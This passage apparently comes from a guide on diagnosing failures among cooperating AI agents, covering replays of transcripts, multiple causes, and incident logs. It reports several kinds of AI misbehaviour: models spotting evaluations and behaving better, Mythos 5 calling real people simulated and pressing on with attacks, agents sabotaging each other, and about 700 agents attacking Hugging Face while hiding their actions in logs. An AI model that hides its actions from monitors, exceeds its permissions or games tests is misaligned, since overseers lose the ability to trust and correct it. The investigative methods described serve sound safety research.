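Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. They also think Claude Opus 5.5's better behaviour may partly reflect its suspicion that they were evaluating its alignment. A purchasing agent that turns down a chance to harm another firm may have no tendency to cause such harm, or it may have detected that the offer was artificial.

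Harmful behaviour is also ambiguous if the agent says that no real people are involved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating the behaviour as important evidence. Their own case supports this, since Mythos 5 had described real people as simulated.

An agent that behaves well because it recognises tests may pass several tests, such as the message test and the hostility test, for that same reason. An investigator who treats the results as independent will then be too confident. This problem may be growing, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

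### More than one cause

The worked update assumes that the failure had only one cause. In the fact-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 finished 46% as many tasks as the program used as the standard. This rose to 71% when requests were automated and 76% when replies were automated. Stating the procedure raised the model's original output by 78%, and paying for each fact sent raised it by 47%. The model seems to have had trouble with both requesting and sending facts, so calling it only "unwilling" or only "unable" would leave out part of the problem.

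Testing causes one at a time can miss both of them. Suppose the purchasing agents must also name the same delivery date, and their firms write dates differently. Messages would clear up the date, but the agents would still hold out for incompatible shares. Making their interests identical would settle the shares, but the dates would still clash. The investigator has to try the two changes together. With invented figures, the rates of agreement might be:

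| | Different interests | Identical interests |
|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 0% | 0% |
| **Messages** | 0% | 95% |

The cause of failure can also change during an interaction, as when the Claude agents with incompatible programming jobs began to sabotage each other. If the supplier repeated its offer every week, the bakeries' agents might miscoordinate in the first week and claim more in the second as punishment. Each failure therefore needs its own diagnosis, starting from what the agents knew just before it.

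An agent's account of its own behaviour can change too. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and later to almost zero, then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the model's record of its work for the second time. Answers given at the end would have misrepresented what the model would have said when it chose the plan.

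Timing also affects how well a remedy works. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A message sent to a purchasing agent just before it makes its claim may therefore work better in a test than the same message would in a long negotiation.

### Incidents that nobody can rerun

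If the supplier never repeats its offer, the investigator has only the logs, which can be enough when they show what each agent knew. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, reviewed 242 records of failures that annotators had already attributed to misalignment between agents, looking for cases in which one agent had clearly acted without taking account of what another knew or intended. They found 39 clear cases and classed 21 as ambiguous because the record supported rival readings or contained another possible cause. Most of the rest contained no problem that fitted their criteria, so the logs may still have been enough to diagnose some of those failures in other ways.

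In a pilot, two people sorted 18 records independently and agreed on 17. This suggests that people can apply the categories consistently, but the two sorters could have misread a record in the same way.

Agents may also tamper with the logs. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators concluded that the attackers mainly wanted to understand how their own tests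 were scored, which would make the harm to Hugging Face a means to an end.

Replays can test explanations that the logs alone can't confirm. Järviniemi and colleagues changed some of the information in a summary of the original run and let the model continue from there, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. Such comparisons can separate causes that produce similar behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 had also attacked a real company, but Anthropic found that it attacked much less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Opus 4.7 had wrongly assumed that it had permission, while Mythos 5 continued despite most of the evidence that its targets were real.

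Replays can mislead too, because the simulator may produce unrealistic results and a model may continue harmful behaviour simply because the transcript already contains some. A single run can also be unrepresentative. For example, an internal Anthropic model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but kept attacking in most replays.

For the bakeries, the investigator could replay A's agent many times from just before its claim, telling it in one added line that firm B's claim is fixed at $5,000. A's agent can now get $5,000 by claiming that amount, and nothing by claiming more. If it usually claims $5,000, it had probably either expected B to use the same rule or gambled that B would claim less. If it still claims $6,000, neither explanation fits. It may be defending a standard of fairness, punishing B, trying to make B lose, or failing to use what it was told.
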